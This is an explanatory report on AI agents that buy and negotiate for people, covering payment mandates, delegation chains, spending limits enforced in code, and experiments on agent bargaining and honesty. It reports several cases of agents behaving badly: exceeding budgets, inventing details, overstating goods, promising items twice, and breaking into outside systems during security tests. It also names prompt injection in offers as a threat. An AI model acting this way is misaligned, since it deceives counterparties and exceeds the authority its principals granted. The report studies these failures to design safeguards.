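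Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines may suit a café better, because it serves businesses. A company issues credentials to its agents and sets what they may buy and how much they may spend, and the system enforces these limits at the point of payment. The merchant can see which business the agent represents. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within such limits. In a separate live purchase, an agent used Verifiable Intent to buy a cup of coffee.

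Payment protocols prove an agent's authority only once the parties have agreed on a price, but a dealer may want proof before its own agent starts bargaining. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) argues that a third party, such as a website or another agent, should be able to verify this authority even when no payment is involved. It should be able to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions the agent needs for specific actions.

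The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards for logging in and granting access. South and colleagues compare delegating to an agent with letting a calendar application read someone's appointments, but think agents need more care because they are more autonomous. AP2 takes almost the opposite approach to identity. It is meant to restrict the agent so tightly that the merchant doesn't have to trust it, and merchants who want to know who the agent is have to arrange that separately. The café's dealer could reasonably use both, checking at the start who the agent represents and at the end what it may buy.

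None of these designs is yet a settled standard, so a café owner should not expect a used-equipment dealer to support any particular one. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that a FIDO working group would review and develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has also released a draft framework, which would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reported that Mastercard's chief executive called the current arrangements a patchwork and said that the volume of agent purchases was not yet significant.

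### Passing authority down a chain

An agent may need help from other agents, which then have to prove their authority too. Suppose the $3,700 does not include delivery. The café's agent would hire a freight agent, which would use a booking agent to reserve a van. The owner's mandate forbids this because it allows only a single payment to the seller and lets other agents only search. The café's agent asks the owner, who adds permission for one delivery costing up to $150. The total would be at most $3,850, which is within her limit of $4,000 including delivery.

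| Agent | Receives authority from | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café's agent | Owner | Buy one machine and arrange delivery | $4,000 in total |
| Freight agent | Café's agent | Deliver one machine from dealer to café by Friday | $150 |
| Booking agent | Freight agent | Reserve one van for Thursday | $120 |

Each agent passes on only what the smaller task needs, as the DeepMind framework also recommends. The freight agent receives the two addresses and the machine's weight, but not the café's budget or card number.

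The wallet should approve a payment only if it satisfies every limit above it in the chain. For a delivery costing *d*, that means:

*d* ≤ 120, *d* ≤ 150 and 3,700 + *d* ≤ 4,000

If the freight agent dishonestly gives the booking agent a limit of $500, the wallet still refuses anything over $150, because the café's agent never authorized the freight agent to spend more. AP2 has a similar rule, which requires whoever checks a chain of mandates to test the deal against the limits in every open mandate in the chain. But the current version of AP2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so the café's chain would need additional software.

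Checking each payment separately is also not enough. If the freight agent hires two booking agents and gives each a $120 limit, they can spend $240 between them without either exceeding its limit. The wallet has to keep a running total of their spending and check it against the freight agent's $150 limit. Even that can fail if two $120 requests arrive together, because the wallet may read the total as $0 for both and approve them before recording either payment.

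*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes closing this gap by reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential. The first request reserves $120 and leaves $30, so the second fails. The proposed system limits both individual transactions and their total. It also looks up an agent's authority in the same company records that govern human staff, which would matter more to a café chain with several buyers than to a single owner.

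Cancelling authority is harder than granting it. Suppose a mechanic finds a crack in the boiler on Thursday morning and the owner calls off the purchase. The booking agent still holds a mandate with a valid signature, because the signature records what she approved on Wednesday. She could send a cancellation down the chain, but it would stop at the first agent that was offline or ignored it. Her own agent might be causing the trouble, so she needs a way to revoke its authority without its cooperation.

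A more reliable method is for the wallet to check at payment that every link in the chain is still in force. If the owner has revoked the authority of the café's agent, both agents below it lose theirs. *Provable Authority* includes a check on how recent the status information is each time someone relies on it. Short expiry times are a cruder protection. If every mandate lasts one hour, a cancelled chain stops working within the hour, but someone has to keep renewing a chain that should continue. AP2 recommends short durations and says that the shopping agent should offer a way to manage active mandates, but it leaves management through an outside wallet or bank app for later. Neither method cancels the booking if the booking agent reserved a van on Wednesday evening, and who must pay for the van is a question of law.

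### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

The owner could write "never spend more than $4,000" in the agent's instructions, and the model would probably obey most of the time. But it might ignore the instruction by mistake or because of a prompt injection in one of the dealer's offers. If the limit is set in the wallet instead, the wallet's code refuses any payment that would exceed it, regardless of the model's output.

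AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. All its checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input. This caution is justified even without a hostile dealer. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests, although Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. Those agents were carrying out hacking exercises, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would overspend, but they show that developers of the most capable models cannot yet rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within its authorised scope.

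Only some of the café's instructions can move into code:

| Instruction | What code outside the model can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No more than $4,000 | The amount of each payment | Whether the machine is worth the price |
| One payment, to the named seller | The payee and the number of earlier payments | Whether the seller is honest |
| Authority ends on Friday | The expiry date | Nothing |
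| One used machine in working order | The listing number | Whether the machine works |
| Written account of age, repairs and faults | Whether the checkout includes one | Whether the account is true |
| Ask about anything not covered | Very little | Noticing that something is missing |
| Keep the limit and deadline private | Whether a message contains the figure or the date | Hints, such as "that would just about fit our budget" |

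An agent with one open mandate to spend up to $4,000 might try to buy two machines, each within the limit. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse the mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and suggests that ordinary code check each deal before the agent's key signs it. Wallets and card networks may reject overlapping purchases, but the rules do not require them to, so the owner's protection against paying twice depends partly on the agent's own software. *Provable Authority* describes a proposal by Lan and colleagues for an addition to AP2 that enforces single use when several requests arrive at once. Until something similar becomes standard, the owner would do better to keep no more than $4,000 in the account.

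### What a valid signature cannot show

A signature doesn't show that a deal is wise. If the café's agent pays $3,950 for a machine that another dealer sells for $3,500, every check still passes. A manipulated agent could also buy a machine with a cracked boiler, as long as the owner had approved the listing. AP2 claims only that its limits bound the worst result, which for the café is losing $4,000 and having no machine it can use.

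A signature also doesn't prove that the agent understood its principal. The agent writes the mandate that the owner signs, and the AP2 specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants. Suppose she asks for a machine that two baristas can use at once, but one of the three listings in the draft mandate is for a single-barista machine. She confirms the draft with her fingerprint while serving a customer. The agent can then buy the wrong machine and still have valid proof that she authorized the purchase.

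AP2 presents signed mandates as a safeguard against "hallucination", a language model's tendency to invent details. They do help with errors the agent makes after the owner signs, because those errors will usually conflict with the mandate. But an error in the draft becomes part of what she authorised, and in a dispute the dealer can produce her approval as evidence against her. Having the agent repeat the task back to her helps only if she reads it closely, and to catch an omission she also has to think of what is missing. The draft doesn't mention a 240-volt circuit, for example, and her signature would be just as valid if the café had none.

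## What happens when agents bargain without supervision

Once the dealer's software has checked the signatures, the café's agent can start to bargain, and the café's owner may let it finish the deal alone. Several research groups have tested how well agents do when they close deals without human approval. One group had agents trade real belongings, and the others ran simulations.

### An office market run by agents

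In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded possessions on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

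The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No agent could consult its owner during the trading.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead of Opus. People later handed over the goods sold in only one market, an all-Opus one, and they learned which one it was only after answering a survey. The 186 deals mentioned earlier came from that market, where agents listed more than 500 items. Across all four markets, agents made 782 deals, with a median price of $12.

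The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. The dealer's agent might likewise claim that a technician replaced the boiler seals in March, because sellers of used machines often write such things.

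Anthropic adds in a footnote that the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world. The setting was also unusually low-risk, since the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, the sums were small and one developer had built every agent.

### What the stronger model was worth

Because chance decided who got Haiku in the mixed markets, Anthropic could compare the two models fairly directly.

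| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item when each model sold it once (44 items) | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus was the seller, all markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus was the buyer, all markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

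In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The average differences are smaller, at 12% or 13% of the mean price of about $20. Anthropic warns that the figures for all markets may overstate the effect, because which deals went ahead was not random and Opus may have found better opportunities. There is also no reason to expect the same percentage difference on a $3,700 espresso machine.

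The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. Fairness ratings averaged 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This preference comparison is weak evidence, because with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. Still, these people had seen their results from all four markets before they answered. An ordinary user sees only one result, and so has even less chance of spotting a poor deal.

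Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the gap fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one negotiated throughout as a heartbroken cowboy at its owner's request. Participants chose their own instructions, so this was not a randomised test. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts affect how well their agents perform.

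### Agents that broke their budgets

Project Deal reported prices and satisfaction but did not count how often agents exceeded their limits. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this in simulated sales of real products. The experiment used 50 products sampled from a set of 100 cars, electronic devices and properties with known retail prices. Each of nine language models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's agent knew its budget and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and their instructions forbade paying more than the budget or selling below that cost.

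Each pair negotiated over each product at five budget levels. For a product with a retail price of $5,000 and a wholesale cost of $4,000, the levels would be:

| Level | Rule | Budget | Can both sides respect their limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $6,000 | Yes |
| Retail | Retail price | $5,000 | Yes |
| Mid | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $4,500 | Yes |
| Wholesale | Wholesale cost | $4,000 | Only at exactly $4,000 |
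| Low | 0.8 × wholesale cost | $3,200 | No |

Another model, GPT-4o, read each exchange, picked out the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted it. A negotiation with no agreement after 30 rounds counted as a rejection. GPT-4o had also estimated the wholesale costs, so a sale "below cost" might not lose a real merchant money, but it still broke the seller's instructions.

The table gives the percentage of all negotiations that ended in a deal beyond each limit.

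| Model | Buyer paid more than its budget | Seller accepted less than its cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

(In their text, Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget in over 10% of cases, which doesn't match their own table.)

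These averages understate how often the models failed when the buyer's budget was low. No buyer exceeded its budget at the two highest levels, where it could afford the full retail price, so all the breaches happened at the other three. If each level had the same number of negotiations, Qwen2.5-7B broke its budget in almost 20% of negotiations at those three levels. As a seller, it also accepted a loss in up to about 18.5% of negotiations with low-budget buyers.

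Some buyers with large budgets also wasted money without exceeding them, by paying more than the retail price. Typically the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer told it, and the seller quoted a price close to that amount. For example, a dealer that had listed a machine at $3,700 might learn that the café could pay $4,000 and ask for $3,950, and these agents would accept without objecting. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not make this mistake.

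Other buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until they ran out of rounds. Zhu and colleagues call this deadlock. It was most common among weaker models with low budgets, which should have walked away. Deadlock uses computing time, and a café with a Friday deadline could also lose the chance to buy from someone else.

Large budgets also seemed to make agents settle early. Buyers won larger discounts when they had less to spend, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Part of this may be arithmetic, since a buyer with $4,000 for a $5,000 product needs a 20% discount to stay within budget, while a buyer with $6,000 doesn't need one. But many of the buyers with larger budgets accepted the first price below their limit, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. This gives the café's owner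 a reason to keep the $4,000 limit in the payment account and give her agent a lower target.

### Whether newer models still do this

Every model in that experiment is now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The closest tests, from 2026, suggest that the best models now rarely exceed their limits but still give up a lot of money while staying within them.

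Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had models buy 128 products from a seller that also ran on a language model. Software stopped the seller from selling below cost. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length before replying, never offered more than its budget. Llama-3.3-70B offered more than its budget in 15.6% of negotiations, and one version of Qwen3-30B did in 25.4%. These figures count offers above budget, so they aren't directly comparable with those from the 2025 experiment, which counted completed deals.

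GPT-5.4 captured only 44% of the available gain in the deals it closed. If the café's agent did that, it would pay about $3,737 and leave more than half of the $600 to the dealer. The researchers then trained a much smaller model by rewarding it for savings and penalising it for any offer above budget. It captured 84%, equivalent to a price of about $3,497, and almost never went over budget. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained model's advantage was smaller. It still got better results than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, but it closed only 75% of the possible deals, compared with 91%. An owner who badly needs a machine by Friday might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 because it is more likely to close a deal.

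Keeping to limits and bargaining well appear to be separate abilities. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each against a counterpart that set its prices by a fixed formula. Seven models committed no serious violations, such as offering more than their reservation price, and the worst did so in about 2% of negotiations. One of the seven, GPT-4o-mini, captured only 19% of the possible gain. A simple program that conceded 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer did better. At the other end, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. GLM-5.1 did best in the deals it closed but committed violations in 1.3% of its negotiations.

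In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bought stock from simulated suppliers over a simulated year. None bargained a supplier down to its cost. They scored between about 0.60 and 0.81 on a scale where accepting the opening quote scored 0.50. They also didn't seem to learn from experience, because 16 of the 18 tended to pay more when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier.

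In all three tests, the software at least partly predetermined the counterpart's behaviour. The tests are therefore better evidence of how well a model can stick to a budget than of what happens when two principals both send agents that are free to bargain.

### How agents create, divide and destroy value

The café and the dealer only have to agree on a price, which divides a fixed $600 between them. If they also had to agree on a quantity, some deals could leave both sides worse off than others would. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied this harder kind of bargaining in 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

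In their main experiment, a manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and a shop resells it for $60. The shop's agent knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40, but the manufacturer's agent knows only that the two cases are equally likely. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds. Each offer names a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. If *D* is the uncertain demand, their expected profits are:

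shop's profit = 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

manufacturer's profit = *T* − 30*q*

The expression E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the average number of units the shop will sell, since it can sell neither more than it has nor more than customers want. Adding the two profits together removes *T*:

joint profit = 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − 30*q*

The order quantity determines how much value the deal creates, and the payment only divides that value between the shop and the manufacturer. If demand averages 80 units and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, an order of 80 yields the highest joint profit, about $2,161. An order of 60 would yield about $1,795. When the manufacturer's agent made the first offer, it proposed about 60 units on average, roughly halfway between the two possible levels of demand.

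A shop that expects high demand has a reason to hide it, because the manufacturer would charge more if it knew. Liang and Xu compared the agents with a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is its best response to the other's, given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs logically as offers arrive. The equilibrium shows how quickly ideal bargainers would agree, what quantity they would agree on, and how they would divide the profit.

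The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the main negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the maximum joint profit. Of the missing 4.6 percentage points, 2.9 came from poor terms, mainly poorly chosen quantities, and 1.1 from failed negotiations. The remaining 0.6 came from deals that left one side with an expected loss.

However, they were slow, taking about three rounds where ideal bargainers would need 1.25. The instructions said that a deal lost value with each round. If a deal kept 90% of its value each round, for example, one reached in the third round would be worth 0.9², or 81%, of the same deal in the first. With this penalty, the agents kept only 66% of the maximum. Liang and Xu describe the penalty as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds.

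The clearest failure was accepting contracts with a negative expected profit, which the agents had instructions to reject. Negotiations between the weakest models ended in such a contract 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the three strongest. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models without a built-in reasoning step. In 109 of 138 cases, the shop's agent had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The manufacturer only has to multiply the quantity by $30 to check its position, while the shop has to estimate sales under uncertain demand.

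An agent could also give value away by appearing to be in a hurry. In Liang and Xu's tests, both agents knew how much each round of delay would cost each side. When delay cost the shop little and the manufacturer a lot, the shop's agent took 71% of the joint profit, compared with 40% when the costs were reversed. This supports the café owner's instruction to keep her Friday deadline private, although the tests did not include hidden deadlines. It's less clear whether she should tell her agent to bargain as if it had all month. In one set of tests where waiting cost the shop little, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers when their instructions made them less patient than their principal was.

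### When one side has the better model

All this evidence shows that unequal models produce unequal deals, but the size of the advantage varies widely. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model. Weaker models buying from it paid 1% to 2% more than it would have paid in their place, and weaker models selling to it received 7% to 14% less than it would have. Zhu and colleagues based these figures on only 39 cases, and the average price was over $1 million because the products included property. A 2% difference on the espresso machine would be about $74, roughly a quarter of the café's $300 gain.

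Buying the strongest model available does not always get the owner the best deal, although Project Deal could give the impression that it does. Liang and Xu found that the stronger model did better within one company's models. GPT-5.2 obtained a larger share of the joint profit than GPT-5-mini, whether it was buying or selling. Between companies, a higher capability rank did not guarantee a larger share. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Each model's result depended on its counterpart, so the owner cannot predict her price from a general ranking. Liang and Xu did not test Claude, and their percentages may change with each new release.

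If these differences persist, people who can pay for better agents may regularly gain at the expense of those who cannot. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials used to match agents only with others of similar ability. The second would be hard to apply if Liang and Xu are right, because Qwen3-Max and Gemini-3-Pro are both top models and would probably count as equals. The paper also points out that agents could reduce the inequality of power between online platforms and their users.

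### Which safeguard would have caught each failure

Limits written in code work well against failures that the software can measure. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the test software intercepts any purchase above the buyer's budget and makes the agent choose again. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks wherever a firm uses weaker models, and a cap on bargaining rounds to limit delay.

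The code has to measure the right thing, though. *EAIR* (2026) describes a simulated company in which agents could each approve payments of up to $20 but shared a quarterly cap of $40. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 trials, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each within the $20 limit. The agent that crossed the cap could usually see the total already spent, but only one of the 48 explicitly acknowledged the cap. The trials used ten different models, so a better model might not have solved the problem. As in the freight agent example, the payment system needed a running total.

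None of these experiments tested all three safeguards against every failure, so many of the entries below are inferences from how each failure happened. The entries for a human assume that the person sees the relevant facts and has time to read them.

| Failure | Sign that reveals it | Hard limit | Better model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer exceeds its budget | Agreed price is above the limit | Yes | Usually | Yes |
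| Seller accepts less than its cost | Agreed price is below the recorded cost | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Several permitted payments exceed a shared cap | Running total is above the cap | Yes, if the code tracks the total | Doubtful | Yes, if shown the total |
| Buyer reveals its budget and overpays | Budget appears in a message, and the price is above the listing | Only if the listed price is also a limit | Yes, for the stronger models tested in 2025 | Yes |
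| Buyer settles too early | Few counteroffers, and a price just under the limit | No | Partly | Only with comparable prices |
| Negotiation reaches deadlock | Same offers continue after a final refusal | Yes, a cap on rounds | Usually | Yes, but slowly |
| Contract has a negative expected profit | Expected revenue is below the payment, or the payment is below cost | Yes, if the code can estimate sales | Yes | Only by doing the calculation |
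| Order is the wrong size | Quantity does not fit expected demand | Partly | Usually | Yes, if they know the demand |
| Weaker model gets a worse price | None in a single deal; the same item fetches a different price with another model | No | Often, but it depends on the counterpart | Probably not |
| Agent buys something its owner already has | The item matches one the owner has | Only with a list of possessions | No, if it lacks the information | Yes, at a glance |
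| Agent invents a detail | Nothing in its instructions or records supports the claim | No | Uncertain | Yes, if its own principal reads the message |

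## When to defer to the other side's agent

The café's agent asks whether the espresso machine's boiler is sound, and the dealer's agent says it is. The café's agent can accept this and bargain accordingly, or treat the boiler's condition as unknown until it has better evidence. Suppose a cracked boiler costs $1,000 to replace and a mechanic charges $150 for an inspection. If the café's agent always believes sellers, it will eventually have to pay for a new boiler. If it never believes them, it will pay for many inspections of boilers that turn out to be sound.

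### Four tests for a claim

It makes sense for an agent to defer only if its counterpart knows more about the point. That isn't enough, because a well-informed dealer can lie convincingly. The café's agent also needs at least one good reason to expect the truth, and one can be enough: the dealer's interests are close to the café's, the café can check the claim, or the dealer will be penalized if the claim is wrong.

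The dealer probably knows more about the boiler, since the machine is in its workshop. But the café's agent is talking to the dealer's agent, which has only the dealer's records. Agents sometimes invent details, as one did in Anthropic's office market, so a fluent answer doesn't show that anyone has looked at the boiler. Asking "How do you know?" helps the café's agent tell a technician's report from a guess.

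The two sides' interests conflict on this point, because the café will pay more if it believes the boiler is sound, whether or not it is. The café can check the claim fairly well by asking for the technician's invoice or sending a mechanic. The dealer has promised nothing in writing, so it may never have to pay for being wrong. The café's agent should therefore not accept the dealer's word alone, but it could reasonably accept the claim if an invoice or a warranty supported it.

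Other claims in the same conversation come out differently:

| Claim by the dealer's agent | Does it know more? | Are interests close? | Can the café check? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler is sound | Yes, if it has a service record | No | Yes, at some cost | Ask for the invoice or a warranty |
| The machine needs a 240-volt circuit | Yes | Yes, a machine that won't run will come back | Yes, in the manual | Accept |
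| Most cafés have such a circuit | Not about this café | Partly | Yes, by asking the owner | Ask the owner |
| Machines of this age sell for $3,900 | Perhaps | No | Yes, in other listings | Look at the listings |
| Another buyer is coming at three o'clock | Yes | No | No | Give it little weight |

### What an unsupported claim can convey

The dealer's bare statement about the boiler is what economists call *cheap talk*, a message that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey when the sender knows a fact, the receiver acts on the message, and the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, the sender reports only the range in which the fact lies. The theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and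 Sobel (1982)*, corrected part of the proof that such equilibria exist.

Suppose the machine's quality *x* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The dealer's agent knows *x*, and the café's agent has to estimate it. The café wants the estimate to equal *x*, while the dealer wants it to be 0.1 too high. For each side, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual estimate and the one it wants.

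Exact reports of quality cannot work. If the café's agent believed every number, the dealer's agent would describe a machine of quality 0.5 as 0.6. The café's agent would learn to subtract 0.1, the dealer's agent would then report 0.7, and the numbers would soon carry no information about the machine's quality.

Two vague messages can survive. Let "poor" mean a quality below some cut-off *t*, and "good" a quality above it. The café's agent estimates *t*/2 after "poor" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "good", the midpoints of the two ranges. A dealer whose machine is exactly at the cut-off must be equally happy with both messages, or dealers with machines close to it would switch. Its preferred estimate, *t* + *b* for a bias of *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

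*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + ¼

*t* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The café's agent estimates 0.15 when it hears "poor" and 0.65 when it hears "good". A dealer with a machine of quality 0.25 wants an estimate of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits that the machine is poor.

The cut-off has to be above zero, which requires a bias below 0.25. At 0.25 or more, every dealer would say "good" and the word would convey nothing, which economists call *babbling*. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it, so *N* messages can be credible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Three messages would need a bias below about 0.083, so a dealer with a bias of 0.1 is limited to two.

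| Dealer's bias | Most messages that can be credible | Cut-offs | Typical error in the café's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

These are upper limits, because babbling is also an equilibrium at any bias. A dealer has no reason to make its messages informative if the café's agent ignores them. The table shows that some honest communication is possible when interests are moderately opposed, although *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes babbling as the only equilibrium when incentives diverge.

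However, a bias of 0.1 may be too low for a used-equipment dealer. It describes a seller who wants the café to overrate the machine slightly but not wildly, perhaps because the café would then return it. A dealer who will never see the café again wants the highest estimate it can get. It would send whichever message produces that estimate, whatever the machine's quality, so the café can learn nothing from its unsupported claims.

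### Giving the dealer a reason to be truthful

A warranty makes exaggeration expensive. Suppose it costs the dealer *k* times the squared gap between the café's estimate *e* and the true quality. The dealer's total loss is then:

(*e* − *x* − *b*)² + *k*(*e* − *x*)²

This is smallest at *e* = *x* + *b*/(1 + *k*), so the warranty divides the bias by 1 + *k*. If *k* is 1, a bias of 0.1 becomes 0.05. Three messages can then be credible, and the café's typical error falls from 0.18 to 0.13.

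The boiler is a simpler case, because it is either sound or cracked. Suppose the café would pay $3,700 for a machine with a sound boiler but only $3,400 if it knew nothing about the boiler. A false claim then earns the dealer $300. If the warranty pays the full $1,000 repair, and *r* is the chance that the crack appears in time and the dealer actually pays, lying loses money when:

1,000*r* > 300, or *r* > 30%

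A 30-day warranty is therefore worth little against a crack that takes three months to leak. A longer warranty is useful even if the café never claims on it, because offering one costs a dealer with a sound boiler almost nothing. If the dealer refuses, the boiler may be faulty.

A bond works the same way, but the dealer puts up the money in advance. It might leave $1,000 in escrow with a third party, who returns it after 60 days unless the boiler fails. This raises *r* because the café doesn't have to chase the dealer for payment. The two sides still have to agree on who decides whether the boiler has failed.

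Repeat dealing can replace a formal guarantee. Suppose the dealer earns $25 a month from selling the café parts, and each month the relationship has a 95% chance of lasting to the next. The dealer's expected future profit is 25 × 0.95/0.05, or $475. If the café would discover the lie and leave, lying to gain $300 isn't worth it. If the monthly chance is 90%, the expected future profit falls to $225 and the lie is worth telling. Repeat dealing also fails if the seller can come back under another name. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market in which one principal uses cheap new identities to flood it with fraudulent listings.

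The café's agent can learn something when the dealer could prove a claim but doesn't. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a seller can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In that setting, a seller with the best machine will prove its quality. Buyers then assume that any silent seller has something worse, so the seller with the second-best machine also prefers to prove its quality, and so on down to nearly the worst. If the dealer's agent claims to have an invoice for the boiler but won't send it, the café's agent should lower its estimate of the machine's quality. The inference is weaker if the dealer may have lost the paperwork.

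### How sellers' agents describe their goods

Language models don't play the cheap-talk game as the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models the true state, a number, and the size of their bias, then asked each for a message to a receiver. The models generally reported the true state plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Models told to maximise their own payoff sent much the same reports as models told to be honest.

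A receiver with information about this habit could subtract the bias and recover the truth, but the café's agent can't tell what the dealer's bias is or which model it is talking to. The experiment also scored messages with a statistical receiver fitted to each sender's past messages, so being vague would only have hurt the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't show what these models would do when being vague helps the sender.

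A seller's instructions can matter more than its model's usual behavior. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents, 20 of which ran on the model being tested. The ordinary instructions told agents to describe each item's condition truthfully, and across five tested models, agents tried to overstate it nine times. When the tested agents were also told to exploit other traders, the total rose to 1,056. GPT-5.4's count went from two to 677, while the counts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini barely changed. The café's agent cannot see the instructions given to the dealer's agent, so it shouldn't infer that agent's honesty from the reputation of its model.

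Honest instructions did not make every claim reliable either. All five models sometimes promised the same item to two buyers. They made 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 when they had sales targets and deadlines. So the dealer's agent might be right about the boiler but wrong that the machine is still for sale.

In the same simulation, buyers' agents could inspect goods before confirming a purchase in person, but the inspection failed as a check because it returned the quality stated in the listing. Under the exploitative instructions, sellers completed 370 sales of goods that were unavailable or worse than described, and in 356 of them the buyer's agent had inspected first. To estimate what a real inspection might achieve, Wang and colleagues assumed that it would reveal the problem and that the buyer would then refuse. The exploitative instructions raised a tested agent's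 average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 without that assumption, but only from $17.65 to $18.18 with it. This calculation assumes ideal inspections, but it supports having a mechanic inspect a car rather than asking the dealer's agent about it again.

### First offers and false credentials

An agent can defer to a seller without considering any particular claim. If it accepts the first reasonable offer, it relies on that seller's idea of a good deal instead of comparing sellers itself. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found this habit in every model they tested for *Magentic Marketplace*, a study mostly by Microsoft researchers.

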